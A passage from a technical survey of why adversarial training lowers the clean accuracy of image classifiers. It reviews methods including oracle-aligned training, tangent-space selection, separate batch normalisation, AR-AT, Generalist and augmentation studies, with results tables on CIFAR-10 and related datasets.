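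Yet excessive invariance did not lower clean accuracy on MNIST. Both the robust and the ordinary networks agreed with people on 99% of the unaltered digits. MNIST digits are neat and centred, so the altered shapes that the networks get wrong rarely occur in the test set. The networks can also use features that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and remains useful under an attack of size 0.4, but it is probably a poor guide to handwritten eights in general. Wrong labels inside the ball should lower clean accuracy only when they conflict with the correct labels of real pictures that the network must also classify.

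Such conflicts are more likely with photographs, which vary more. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training* shows five CIFAR-10 pictures after attacks on an adversarially trained network. At a budget of 8/255, the pictures keep their class, though some look mixed. At 16/255, several are ambiguous, such as a ship that could be an aeroplane, and at 32/255 the class has changed. This can happen despite the wide gap that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes, because that gap is between pictures in the dataset, and an attacked picture can fall inside it.

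Attacks on ordinary networks look like noise, but a robust network's gradient points towards realistic changes to the input. PGD follows that gradient, so as the network becomes more robust, the attacked examples are more likely to stop matching the labels used in training.

### Oracle-aligned training at 16/255

Addepalli and colleagues blame this conflict for the large drop in clean accuracy at 16/255. In their example, an attacked frog looks partly like a deer, but training still requires the answer "frog". Their Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, where the "oracle" is a person's judgement, builds on TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation. Once the rising budget passes 12/255, the method alternates between two kinds of training step:

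- One step uses a PGD attack that may change the visible class. Instead of requiring the prediction for the clean picture, it sets a blended target, α times that prediction plus 1 − α times the prediction for a more heavily attacked copy. The weight α falls from 1 to 0.8.
- The other step uses an attack that should preserve the class. It maximises the loss minus LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, computed from a network's activations.

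If the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 for the clean picture and 0.3 for the heavily attacked one, the blended target at α = 0.8 is 0.78. The network's own prediction substitutes for a person's judgement, which would be too expensive to collect during training.

Addepalli and colleagues also trained versions without some of these components. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

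| Training up to 16/255 | Clean | GAMA-PGD, 8/255 | GAMA-PGD, 16/255 | Square Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD, fixed budget | 64.9 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 32.3 |
| TRADES-based method, fixed budget | 71.6 | 47.6 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| The same, rising budget | 77.2 | 50.5 | 24.9 | 32.0 |
| With blended target only | 78.5 | 50.6 | 24.1 | 31.4 |
| With LPIPS only | 79.3 | 50.6 | 23.7 | 31.2 |
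| With both | 80.2 | 51.4 | 22.7 | 31.2 |

The complete method has 15.3 points higher clean accuracy than plain PGD training. Only 3.1 of those points come from the blended target and LPIPS, the components designed to deal with changed classes. Another 6.7 come from the different base method and 5.5 from the rising budget. Wrong labels inside the ball therefore seem to explain about a fifth of the difference. The true share could be larger, because the rising budget also reduces the time the network spends training on ambiguous pictures.

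Together, the blended target and LPIPS lowered robust accuracy at 16/255 by 2.2 points under GAMA-PGD but by only 0.8 under Square Attack. Addepalli and colleagues found that Square Attack's changes leave the visible class intact. This suggests that much of the lost robustness was on images whose class had become ambiguous, although the smaller drop may also reflect that Square Attack is the weaker attack.

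The effect of image contrast also supports this view. Low-contrast images change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, and the method's advantage over TRADES with weight perturbation was largest on high-contrast images. That baseline did best when trained with a smaller budget, reaching 80.5% clean accuracy and 19.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255. The complete method reached 80.2% and 22.1%. Much of the usual penalty for training at 16/255 is therefore avoidable.

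### Accuracy gained by promising less

A real attacker does not have to stay inside the ball used in training. Shrinking or reshaping the ball can raise clean accuracy just because the network is trained to resist fewer perturbations. A gain in clean accuracy is evidence against the original ball only if robust accuracy at the original budget does not fall.

MMA, which gives each image its own budget based on its distance from the class boundary, fails this test in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was two points higher than that of PGD training with weight averaging (85.5% versus 83.5%), but its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was almost thirteen points lower (37.2% versus 49.9%).

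The test is harder to apply at budgets that can change a picture's class, because a network is right to answer "deer" when the perturbation has turned a frog into a deer. Choosing a better measure of distance does not easily solve this, because Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding one that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as classification itself. With such a distance, one could classify any picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

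### Choosing pictures by their tangential component

Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, argue that attacks distort the class boundary when they push pictures far off the data manifold. Their method, TART, estimates the manifold's tangent space at each training picture, the flat space that best matches the surface there. An autoencoder first compresses the picture into 128 numbers. TART varies each number slightly, rebuilds the pictures and records the main direction in which they change. With these 128 directions as the columns of a matrix A, the tangential component of an attack from x to x* is

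‖A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ(x* − x)‖

which is the length of the part of the change that runs along the surface. In each batch, TART trains on the attacked version of the half of the pictures with the largest tangential components, and on the unaltered version of the rest.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, TART raised the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-32-10 from 81.5% to 83.5% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.9% to 36.6%. On Tiny-ImageNet at a budget of 0.01, clean accuracy rose from 49.9% to 53.2%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly, from 25.3% to 25.1%. TART therefore passes the security test, but against a weak baseline. Random crops and flips can't be used with TART because it computes the tangent spaces in advance, so Yi and colleagues trained all the networks without them. By comparison, Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained WideResNet-28-10 kept 51.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

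It is also unclear whether the tangent space is responsible for the gain. TART selects which pictures to attack, not the direction of each attack, and the attacks it keeps still lie mostly off the surface. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the angle between the attack and the tangent space ranged from 57° to 81°, and even at 57° the off-surface part makes up 84% of the length. Leaving half the pictures unaltered might raise clean accuracy regardless of which ones were chosen. Yi and colleagues ran the proper control on artificial data from a hemisphere by reversing the selection. TART did better than the reversed version on both clean and attacked inputs in every setting, but the CIFAR-10 comparisons have no such control.

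Their theoretical argument is inconclusive. They prove that a classifier's error rates on clean and attacked inputs differ by at most four times the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs. That distance is 1, its maximum, whenever the sets do not overlap, however close they are. The bound is then 4, which is uninformative because two error rates can't differ by more than 1. Srinivas and colleagues' measurements also count against the argument, since their networks could become steadier under off-manifold changes and still be accurate.

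### Smaller attacks near the class boundary

Wang and colleagues instead adapt the ball to each picture's position. In their experiment with boundary samples, attacking those pictures at the full 8/255 added little robustness. Their method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), checks whether a weak attack, at a fixed fraction of the budget, changes a correct answer. If it does, training uses the weak attack for that picture; otherwise, it uses the full attack.

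RAAT also adds a consistency penalty. The method attacks two augmented copies of a picture and averages the results pixel by pixel. It then penalises the network when its prediction for this average differs from the average of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. Wang and colleagues want the representation to change along with the input as long as the final label stays the same, whereas ordinary adversarial training pushes the network towards one answer for all the altered versions.

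| Dataset and network | PGD, clean | RAAT, clean | PGD, AutoAttack | RAAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9 | 83.7 | 46.7 | 47.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 25.0 | 25.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.3 | 46.8 | 17.1 | 17.9 |

The table gives percentages, and AutoAttack uses the full perturbation budget. Robust accuracy rose in every row, so RAAT did not gain clean accuracy by giving up robustness. But the gains are small, and smaller attacks may not be the main reason for them. Cons-AT, an older method that adds a consistency penalty without shrinking any perturbation ball, reached 83.4% clean accuracy and 47.7% under AutoAttack with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, within 0.3 points of RAAT on both measures.

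### Excess margin

An input's margin is its distance from the class boundary. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training increases the margin more than necessary along certain attack directions, which harms accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly attributes the lower accuracy to enlarged margins, which make clean pictures of one class overlap with attacked pictures of another.

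Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled examples to the training set. Each one lies further out along an attack direction and has another class's label, which trains the network to place the original class's boundary before that point. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. Wang and colleagues collected results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where HAT has 59.2% clean accuracy and 23.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.6% and 25.0% for their own PGD-trained network. The training set-ups differ, so the drop of about one point in robust accuracy may not be due to HAT.

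An artificial problem from the same work shows what an excess margin can look like. The inputs have three coordinates. The two classes form noisy circles, one inside the other, and the third coordinate, x₃, separates them completely. Yi and colleagues trained a small network on this problem. Ordinary training gave 100% clean and 56% robust accuracy, while standard adversarial training gave 92% clean and 77% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network had an unbounded margin in the x₃ direction, so no change in x₃ alters its answer.

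The network has therefore stopped using x₃, which predicts the class perfectly but can be disturbed by an attacker. The fragile-feature view describes the same loss in different words. But TART reached 96% clean and 79% robust accuracy on the same problem with a finite margin, so standard adversarial training had reduced the network's use of x₃ more than robustness required.

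## The view that the training procedure adds avoidable cost

Even with enough data and a suitable perturbation ball, training may produce worse weights than necessary. TRADES and many other methods train one network on clean and attacked images together, so both kinds of image influence every weight update and the averages the network uses to rescale its activations. If this sharing causes part of the loss in clean accuracy, a better procedure should recover that part without extra data, smaller attacks or weaker robustness.

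### Gradients that pull in different directions

Training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, rather than the input as in PGD, and clean and attacked pictures can produce very different gradients. Suppose a network has two weights, and the step (3, 1) lowers the loss on clean pictures fastest, while (−2, 1) lowers the loss on attacked pictures fastest. For small steps, the rate at which any step lowers a loss is its dot product with the step that lowers that loss fastest. The clean step alone lowers the clean loss at a rate of 10, and the attacked step alone lowers the attacked loss at a rate of 5. Their sum, (1, 2), lowers the clean loss at a rate of only 5 and leaves the attacked loss unchanged.

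Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measure this conflict as

μ = ‖g_c‖ · ‖g_a‖ · (1 − cos(g_c, g_a))

where g_c and g_a are the gradients for clean and attacked pictures. They proved an upper limit on μ that grows with the square of the perturbation budget. One way to see why is that μ is never more than half the squared distance between the two gradients. If the gradient changes smoothly with the picture, that distance grows at most in proportion to ε. When they trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten ones from twos, μ grew almost quadratically with the budget, while both clean and robust accuracy fell.

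At the best compromise between two losses, their weighted gradients must cancel, because otherwise a further step would reduce the total. Opposed gradients would therefore appear whether or not a better procedure could avoid the trade-off, so finding them does not show that the conflict causes the loss of accuracy.

As a remedy, Xue and colleagues propose adding some of the clean gradient to the attacked gradient until the angle between the result and the clean gradient is small enough. In the two-weight example, a target cosine of 0.8 gives the step (1.5, 2.17). The clean loss falls at a rate of 6.7 instead of 5, but the attacked loss rises at a rate of 0.8, so for this step at least, the method favours clean accuracy over robustness. Over a full training run on CIFAR-10, however, they report gains in both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD.

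*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) arrived at nearly the opposite rule. It combines the gradients from clean pictures, from attacked pictures, and from attacked pictures with the network's weights adversarially perturbed (AWP). For each batch, it tries a small step along each gradient and measures how far the correct class leads on the attacked pictures. It then chooses the mixture that should increase this lead most. The clean gradient soon had a negative coefficient in almost every batch.

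When Ye and colleagues lowered this amount by hand from 0.1 to −0.2 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 55.5% to 57.4% but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 81.2%, so the change traded one for the other. With a tight limit on the mixture, though, the method slightly outperformed AWP on both measures, with 83.8% versus 82.6% clean accuracy and 51.3% versus 51.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. The gains on CIFAR-100 were larger, at 3.8 and 1.8 points. With a bigger network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by half a point but clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

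### Mixed statistics in batch normalisation

Batch normalisation keeps a network's activations on a steady scale. For each channel of a layer, it subtracts the mean over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. At test time, it uses running averages of the means and standard deviations from training.

Suppose a channel's activations have a mean of 0 for clean pictures and 2 for attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2. After normalisation, the clean activations have a mean of −0.71 instead of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1.

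In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) attributed the weak robustness of networks trained on both clean and attacked images to normalising the two together. Giving each kind its own normalisation layers made the networks robust again. The drawback, as *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out, is that the network has no information at test time about whether an image is clean or attacked.

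Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested whether the statistics are the cause. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using equal parts clean images and images attacked at 8/255. They gave the two kinds of image separate statistics in one test and a separate learned scale and shift in another. The table gives accuracy in percent.

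| Normalisation | Settings used at test time | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | Shared | 88.1 | 49.8 | 7.0 |
| All separate | Attacked | 82.8 | 51.3 | 46.2 |
| All separate | Clean | 94.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Only scale and shift separate | Attacked | 81.9 | 51.0 | 44.6 |
| Only statistics separate | Attacked | 85.5 | 49.4 | 43.0 |

Either change restored most of the robustness at this budget. At 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 10.6% with separate statistics alone and 23.4% with a separate scale and shift. Zhang and colleagues also found that clean and attacked pictures produce nearly the same statistics when the scale and shift are the same. They conclude that the two kinds of picture are similar as data, but that the network is learning two tasks that need partly different weights.

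PGD can greatly overstate robustness for this kind of training. In the top row, the shared network has high clean accuracy and appears robust under PGD, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 7.0%.

Separate normalisation fixes the problems with mixed training but does not improve on plain PGD training. Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 was about as accurate and robust as the fully separate version. Plain PGD training uses only attacked pictures, so it has neither mixed statistics nor a competing clean loss, yet it still loses clean accuracy. Neither problem can be the direct cause of the decline in its clean accuracy as the budget increases.

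### AR-AT and its ablations

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2025), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, address both problems in a method called AR-AT. Its loss is

α · L(f(x′), y) + β · L(f_c(x), y) + γ · D(h(z′), z)

where x is the clean picture, x′ is the attacked one, and z and z′ are their representations. f and f_c are the same network with separate normalisation layers for attacked and clean pictures. The last term penalises the distance D between the two representations.

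A plain penalty of this kind can shrink the distance by moving the attacked representation z′ towards the clean representation z, or by moving z towards z′. Moving z may damage a good representation, so AR-AT treats it as a fixed target in this term, an operation called stop-gradient. A small extra network h, the predictor, maps z′ to a prediction of z, which makes training steadier. At test time every picture goes through the normalisation layers for attacked pictures, so there is no need to detect whether a picture has been attacked.

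Waseda and colleagues added these parts one by one to a ResNet-18 trained with a plain penalty. The similarity column gives the cosine similarity between the penalty's gradient and that of the classification losses on CIFAR-10. Accuracies are in percent, and AA stands for AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Parts added | Gradient similarity | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
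| None | 0.06 | 82.9 | 46.5 | 60.2 | 19.7 |
| Stop-gradient | 0.68 | 82.5 | 45.2 | 61.6 | 20.2 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.14 | 84.4 | 48.0 | 62.4 | 22.5 |
| Both | 0.59 | 85.5 | 49.3 | 67.0 | 22.3 |
| Both, with predictor | – | 87.2 | 49.3 | 67.6 | 22.4 |

Stop-gradient removed most of the conflict, but using it alone on CIFAR-10 slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy. This is good evidence that gradient conflict is not a sufficient explanation. Separate normalisation helped in every case, and stop-gradient helped when combined with it, especially on CIFAR-100. Waseda and colleagues suggest that stop-gradient weakens the penalty, so clean and attacked representations drift apart and the mixing of statistics gets worse. The predictor's contribution is less certain, because their supplementary results give 86.3% clean accuracy for the full combination on CIFAR-10.

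Similar changes to TRADES raised its clean accuracy from 81.3% to 85.6% and left accuracy under AutoAttack at about 48.5%. Some of the loss in clean accuracy under TRADES is therefore avoidable. Removing stop-gradient or separate normalisation from the modified version lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 and 4.7 points respectively, but raised robust accuracy by 0.4 and 1.4 points, so these parts also trade some robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

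The trained AR-AT network still contains a classifier that is more accurate on clean images. Switching to the normalisation layers for clean images, with all other weights unchanged, raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 92.8% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 52.1% to 2.0%.

### Generalist: separate networks with combined weights

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, avoid joint updates altogether. They train two copies of a network, one on clean pictures and one on attacked pictures, each with its own learning rate and other settings. After every step, a third copy moves slightly towards a weighted average of the two:

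θ ← 0.999 θ + 0.001 (γ θ_attacked + (1 − γ) θ_clean)

This third copy is the final classifier and is no larger than an ordinary network. After a warm-up of 75 epochs, both training copies restart from its weights every few epochs. Averaging two networks with very different weights usually produces a poor network, and the restarts keep the two copies' weights similar.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Generalist reached 89.1% clean accuracy and 46.1% under AutoAttack. Training one network on the average of the clean and attacked losses gave 87.3% and 40.1%, so keeping the updates separate seems to help. The improvement over plain adversarial training was much smaller on ImageNet. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, clean accuracy rose from 64.0% to 65.5% for a ResNet-50 and from 68.5% to 68.9% for a larger network. Robust accuracy rose by 0.9 and 1.5 points, respectively.

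The method's settings still involve trade-offs. In a version with a third training copy for L2 attacks, restarting the copies every epoch increased robustness to L∞ attacks but reduced clean accuracy. The proof for the method assumes convex losses and bounds the combined network's error, but it does not show that separate training is better than joint training.

### One network for many budgets

A network could also change its behaviour to suit the attack. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced a network with an extra input that sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy at test time. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) uses the perturbation budget itself as the extra input. Its Threat Conditional Network (TCN) turns the budget into a scale and a shift for each channel, which increases the number of weights by 4.6%.

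During training, the perturbation budget is chosen at random from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255. Zero has probability M/(M + 4), and the other four budgets are equally likely. With M = 3, about 43% of the draws are clean and each positive budget accounts for about 14%. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under twenty-step PGD.

| Training | Budget given to the network at test time | Clean | PGD at 8/255 |
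|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD at 8/255 | None | 84.1 | 43.1 |
| PGD at random budgets | None | 87.6 | 39.2 |
| TCN | Always 0 | 93.9 | 11.7 |
| TCN | Always 8/255 | 87.4 | 45.2 |
| TCN | The true test budget | 93.9 | 45.2 |

The last row is the main result, but it requires someone to give the network the attack's perturbation budget. Hou and Liu leave unknown budgets to future work. Without that information, the fair comparison is between 87.4% and 84.1% clean accuracy.

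Even this advantage disappears under AutoAttack. At 8/255, TCN's robust accuracy is 25.3%, compared with 31.3% for the paper's PGD-trained ResNet-18. For a WideResNet-28-10, the figures are 24.5% and 37.5%. The paper says TCN matches or beats the best baseline at every budget and under every attack, but its own figures contradict this. The baselines are also weak, since the PGD-trained WideResNet-28-10 of Wang and colleagues was over 13 points more robust.

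Changing the share of clean examples shows that a trade-off remains even when the network is given the budget. For the WideResNet, raising the clean share from 20% to 50% increased clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.9% and lowered accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 48.3% to 43.7%. The pattern was less regular for ResNet-18, where a moderate clean share improved both accuracies.

### Clean accuracy at equal robustness

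Differences between baselines can make a new method look better than it is. The following table collects CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, in percent.

| Network | Training | Source | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | Waseda and colleagues | 83.8 | 42.4 |
| ResNet-18 | PGD | *Generalist++* | 84.3 | 44.4 |
| ResNet-18 | PGD | Wang and colleagues | 82.9 | 46.7 |
| PreActResNet-18 | PGD, averaged weights | Wang and colleagues | 83.5 | 49.9 |
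| ResNet-18 | AR-AT | Waseda and colleagues | 87.8 | 49.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Generalist | *Generalist++* | 89.1 | 46.1 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD | Waseda and colleagues | 86.1 | 46.3 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD | Ye and colleagues | 85.7 | 51.8 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AR-AT | Waseda and colleagues | 90.9 | 50.8 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AR-AT, averaged weights | Waseda and colleagues | 90.1 | 54.0 |
| WideResNet-32-10 | PGD | *Generalist++* | 87.3 | 46.1 |
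| WideResNet-32-10 | Generalist | *Generalist++* | 91.0 | 52.9 |

Against the stronger baselines, most of the gain in robustness disappears, but clean accuracy is still four to six points higher. Generalist always averages weights over time, so its ResNet-18 should be compared with the PGD baseline that does the same. In that comparison, its clean accuracy is 5.6 points higher and its robust accuracy is 3.8 points lower, which could just be a different point on the same trade-off curve between the two.

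Waseda and colleagues provide a better test by varying the training budget of a strong rival, TRADES with AWP, on a WideResNet-34-10. With both methods trained at 8/255, AR-AT had 5.9 points more clean accuracy but was 4.2 points less robust. With AR-AT trained at 9/255 and the rival at 5/255, both reached 52.6% under AutoAttack, with clean accuracies of 89.8% for AR-AT and 87.8% for the rival. At equal robustness, AR-AT's advantage is therefore about two points, roughly a third of the original difference. AR-AT improves the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness but does not remove it, since raising its budget from 8/255 to 9/255 lowered its clean accuracy by a full point.

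AR-AT, Generalist and TCN also lack tests with strong adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence. This matters less for AR-AT and Generalist, because both produce ordinary networks that AutoAttack can attack directly. TCN has a budget setting that an attacker could exploit. If a detector supplied the budget and an attacker could make it report zero, accuracy at 8/255 would be at most 11.7%, which is TCN's accuracy under PGD with the budget set to zero.

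## Which observations separate the explanations

All five explanations predict that clean accuracy usually falls as the training budget grows, so measuring that fall again would not help choose between them. They differ on whether the loss would persist with unlimited training data, whether the change in sensitivity causes the loss or only accompanies it, and whether accuracy falls when every perturbation ball stays inside the true class.

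### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Does the loss survive unlimited data? | Would steadiness under shifts and rotations restore accuracy? | Is there a loss when every ball stays inside the true class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger budgets raise sensitivity to augmentations | Depends on why sensitivity rises | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness gives up fragile features, strong version | Yes | No | No |
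| The same, weak version | Perhaps in part | No | Yes |
| Too little data | No | Only where it makes up for missing data | Yes |
| A fixed ball is the wrong target | Yes | No | No |
| The training procedure adds cost | Yes, with the same procedure | No | Yes |

The strong version of the fragile-feature view, in which some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable, holds only if some perturbation balls cross the true boundary between classes. If the best classifier for clean inputs gave the same answer throughout each ball, no attack could change its answers. It would also be the best robust classifier, so robustness would not reduce clean accuracy. The balls do cross the boundary in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues.

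Proofs that robustness and clean accuracy must conflict can also depend on restricting the classifier to a simple family. Morris and colleagues contrast these proofs with their own limit on how far the decision boundary moves, which applies when the classifier can take any form.

Existing results partly settle whether clean accuracy falls because the perturbation ball crosses the boundary of the true class. At 8/255, balls around CIFAR-10 photographs seem almost always to stay inside the true class, yet adversarially trained networks lose several points of clean accuracy. On MNIST, *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training* notes that changes within the ball can alter the digit a person sees, but clean accuracy stays near 98% even at a budget of 0.4. Crossing the boundary is therefore neither necessary for a loss of clean accuracy nor enough to cause a noticeable one. It could still matter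 for photographs at 16/255. Srinivas and colleagues, whose excessively robust networks lost accuracy sharply, suggest that training should not make a network more robust than the best possible classifier.

Nobody has unlimited photographs, so the question about data remains open. Generated images have narrowed the gap at 8/255 without closing it.

### Explanations that can hold together

The sensitivity explanation can be true alongside most of its rivals, because it describes a change in the network and they describe why training makes the network less accurate. In the seventeen-number example, giving up fragile features made the rule more sensitive to augmentation, and in the three-input regression example a shortage of data had a similar effect. Two explanations conflict only when each is meant to explain the entire drop in clean accuracy. How much each contributes may also change with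 the budget, with ambiguous pictures mattering more at 16/255 than at 8/255.

Sensitivity can also rise without causing the loss. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) contains a proof about inputs arranged in a grid, with one strong number at a fixed place and many weak ones around it. As in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, a rule that withstands an L∞ attack must rely on the strong number. A small rotation or shift hides the strong number among the weak ones by moving it to one of N places (49 if the shift is up to three pixels each way), so hardly any rule can withstand both attacks.

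In the proof's example, augmentation disturbs the strong number, the feature that a robust rule uses. That number never moves in the unaltered data, so sensitivity to its position does not reduce clean accuracy. Any loss of clean accuracy comes from ignoring the weak numbers. The same correlation between rising sensitivity and falling accuracy would appear whether or not the sensitivity caused the loss, so only an intervention on the sensitivity can distinguish the two cases.

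### Stronger augmentation during adversarial training

If sensitivity to rotations and colour changes causes the loss, training on images altered in these ways should restore accuracy. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing AutoAugment, which applies learned combinations of changes in geometry, colour and contrast, with the usual random crops and flips. The table gives accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy measured under the GAMA attack.

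| Network | Training augmentation | Clean | Robust | Clean accuracy on AutoAugment images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Crops and flips | 82.4 | 50.0 | 63.8 |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAugment | 82.5 | 48.1 | 76.4 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Crops and flips | 86.7 | 55.6 | 68.2 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAugment | 86.8 | 54.0 | 82.6 |

Accuracy on the transformed images rose by 13 to 14 points, but clean accuracy hardly changed. This counts against a causal role for augmentation sensitivity, though not conclusively, because AutoAugment may have had two opposite effects. Addepalli and colleagues argue that varied training images reduce overfitting but also look less like the test images, and that this mismatch is worse under attack because attacks act on pixel values.

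DAJAT tries to keep the benefit without the mismatch. It trains on a copy of each picture with simple augmentations, together with one or more AutoAugment copies, and attacks each copy separately. The network has separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of copy, and test pictures go through the layers for simple copies. The training loss also includes a penalty that grows as the network's predictions for the copies diverge.

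A ResNet-18 trained using DAJAT with two AutoAugment copies of each image reached 86.0% clean accuracy and 51.5% under AutoAttack. TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation and weight averaging reached the same robust accuracy but 82.0% clean accuracy. DAJAT also uses fewer attack steps and a perturbation budget that rises during training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of augmentation. When the AutoAugment copies were replaced with two that had only crops and flips, clean accuracy fell to 83.6%, so the more varied transformations added 2.4 points. Robust accuracy under GAMA was also slightly higher with AutoAugment (51.7% against 51.1%), so this gain did not come from giving up robustness.

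Two other results suggest that variety in the training data matters more to these 2.4 points than greater steadiness under augmentation, which could also explain them. Extra copies with Cutout, which blanks out a patch of the image, gave 85.1% clean accuracy, although Cutout neither moves nor rotates anything. DAJAT's gain over the same base method with only crops and flips was also larger where each class had fewer images, at 4.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 on CIFAR-10.

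Addepalli and colleagues did not measure how far the output moves under each transformation, nor did they train ordinary networks on the same copies. AutoAugment is known to help ordinary networks too, so the gap between ordinary and adversarial training may have narrowed by less than DAJAT's gain.

Network size seems to affect the result. Addepalli and colleagues cite earlier experiments with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. CutMix raised a WideResNet-70-16's clean accuracy by 1.2 points and its robust accuracy by 2.9. For a ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6.

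### Steadiness under shifts can reduce robustness

In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) intervened in the opposite direction and found that invariance to circular shifts made networks easier to attack. In their simplest case, the two classes each contain one grey image, and the images are identical except that one has a white dot and the other a black dot. A linear classifier that ignores shifts must weight every pixel equally, so it can use only the average brightness.

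Suppose the image has 32 × 32 pixels, with grey as 0, white as 1 and black as −1. A rule that looks only at the dot's pixel withstands any change smaller than 1. If the rule sums all the pixels instead, the attacker can cancel the dot by changing each one by 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

A nonlinear rule that adds the brightest and darkest values in the image also ignores shifts, and it can do better than a linear rule because it withstands any change below 0.5. A shift-invariant classifier therefore need not be fragile, but Singla and colleagues proved that some very wide shift-invariant networks learn a linear boundary in such simple cases. They also found that shift-invariant networks were less robust with real datasets and realistic architectures. A network that becomes steadier under shifts may therefore gain clean accuracy partly because it has lost robustness, so a test of whether the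 steadiness causes the gain has to hold robustness fixed.

Ordinary training with heavy augmentation shows no simple trade-off between robustness to corruptions and robustness to adversarial attacks. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, trained WideResNet-40-2 networks on CIFAR-10. PixMix, which blends other images into each training image, cut the error on corrupted images from 30.5% to 10.6% and the error under an L2 attack from 77.7% to 65.2%. The error under an L∞ attack stayed near 100%, but it was already 98.5% without PixMix, so it could not have risen much even if PixMix had made the networks more vulnerable.

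### TASER and the effect of crops and flips

Another intervention acts on noise-like directions. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, add a penalty to the training loss that uses the score of the data, s(x). This is the direction in which a small change makes an input more typical of the training data fastest. For a single output f, the penalty is the average square of

Δf(x) + s(x)·∇f(x)

where ∇f is the gradient and Δf, the sum of the second derivatives, describes curvature. If the data lie near a surface, the score points mostly towards or away from it, so the second term mainly measures the response to off-manifold changes.

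A simpler version of the penalty, without the curvature term, worked as intended on artificial data near a sphere. In a problem with 80 inputs, the average response to changes off the surface fell from 0.827 to 0.055, while the response to changes along the surface stayed at about 6.2. So training can suppress off-manifold sensitivity without moving it into on-manifold directions, at least in a small regression problem. A much stronger penalty also reduced the response along the surface, much as happened in Srinivas and colleagues' excessively robust networks.

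Kozyra and Reinert then added the full penalty to TRADES and trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They repeated the experiment, changing only the augmentation. The figures are percentages.

| Augmentation | Clean, TRADES | AutoAttack, TRADES | Clean, with TASER | AutoAttack, with TASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 22.0 | 65.9 | 29.4 |
| Flips | 72.3 | 28.7 | 65.4 | 30.0 |
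| Flips and crops | 74.1 | 34.4 | 61.9 | 25.7 |

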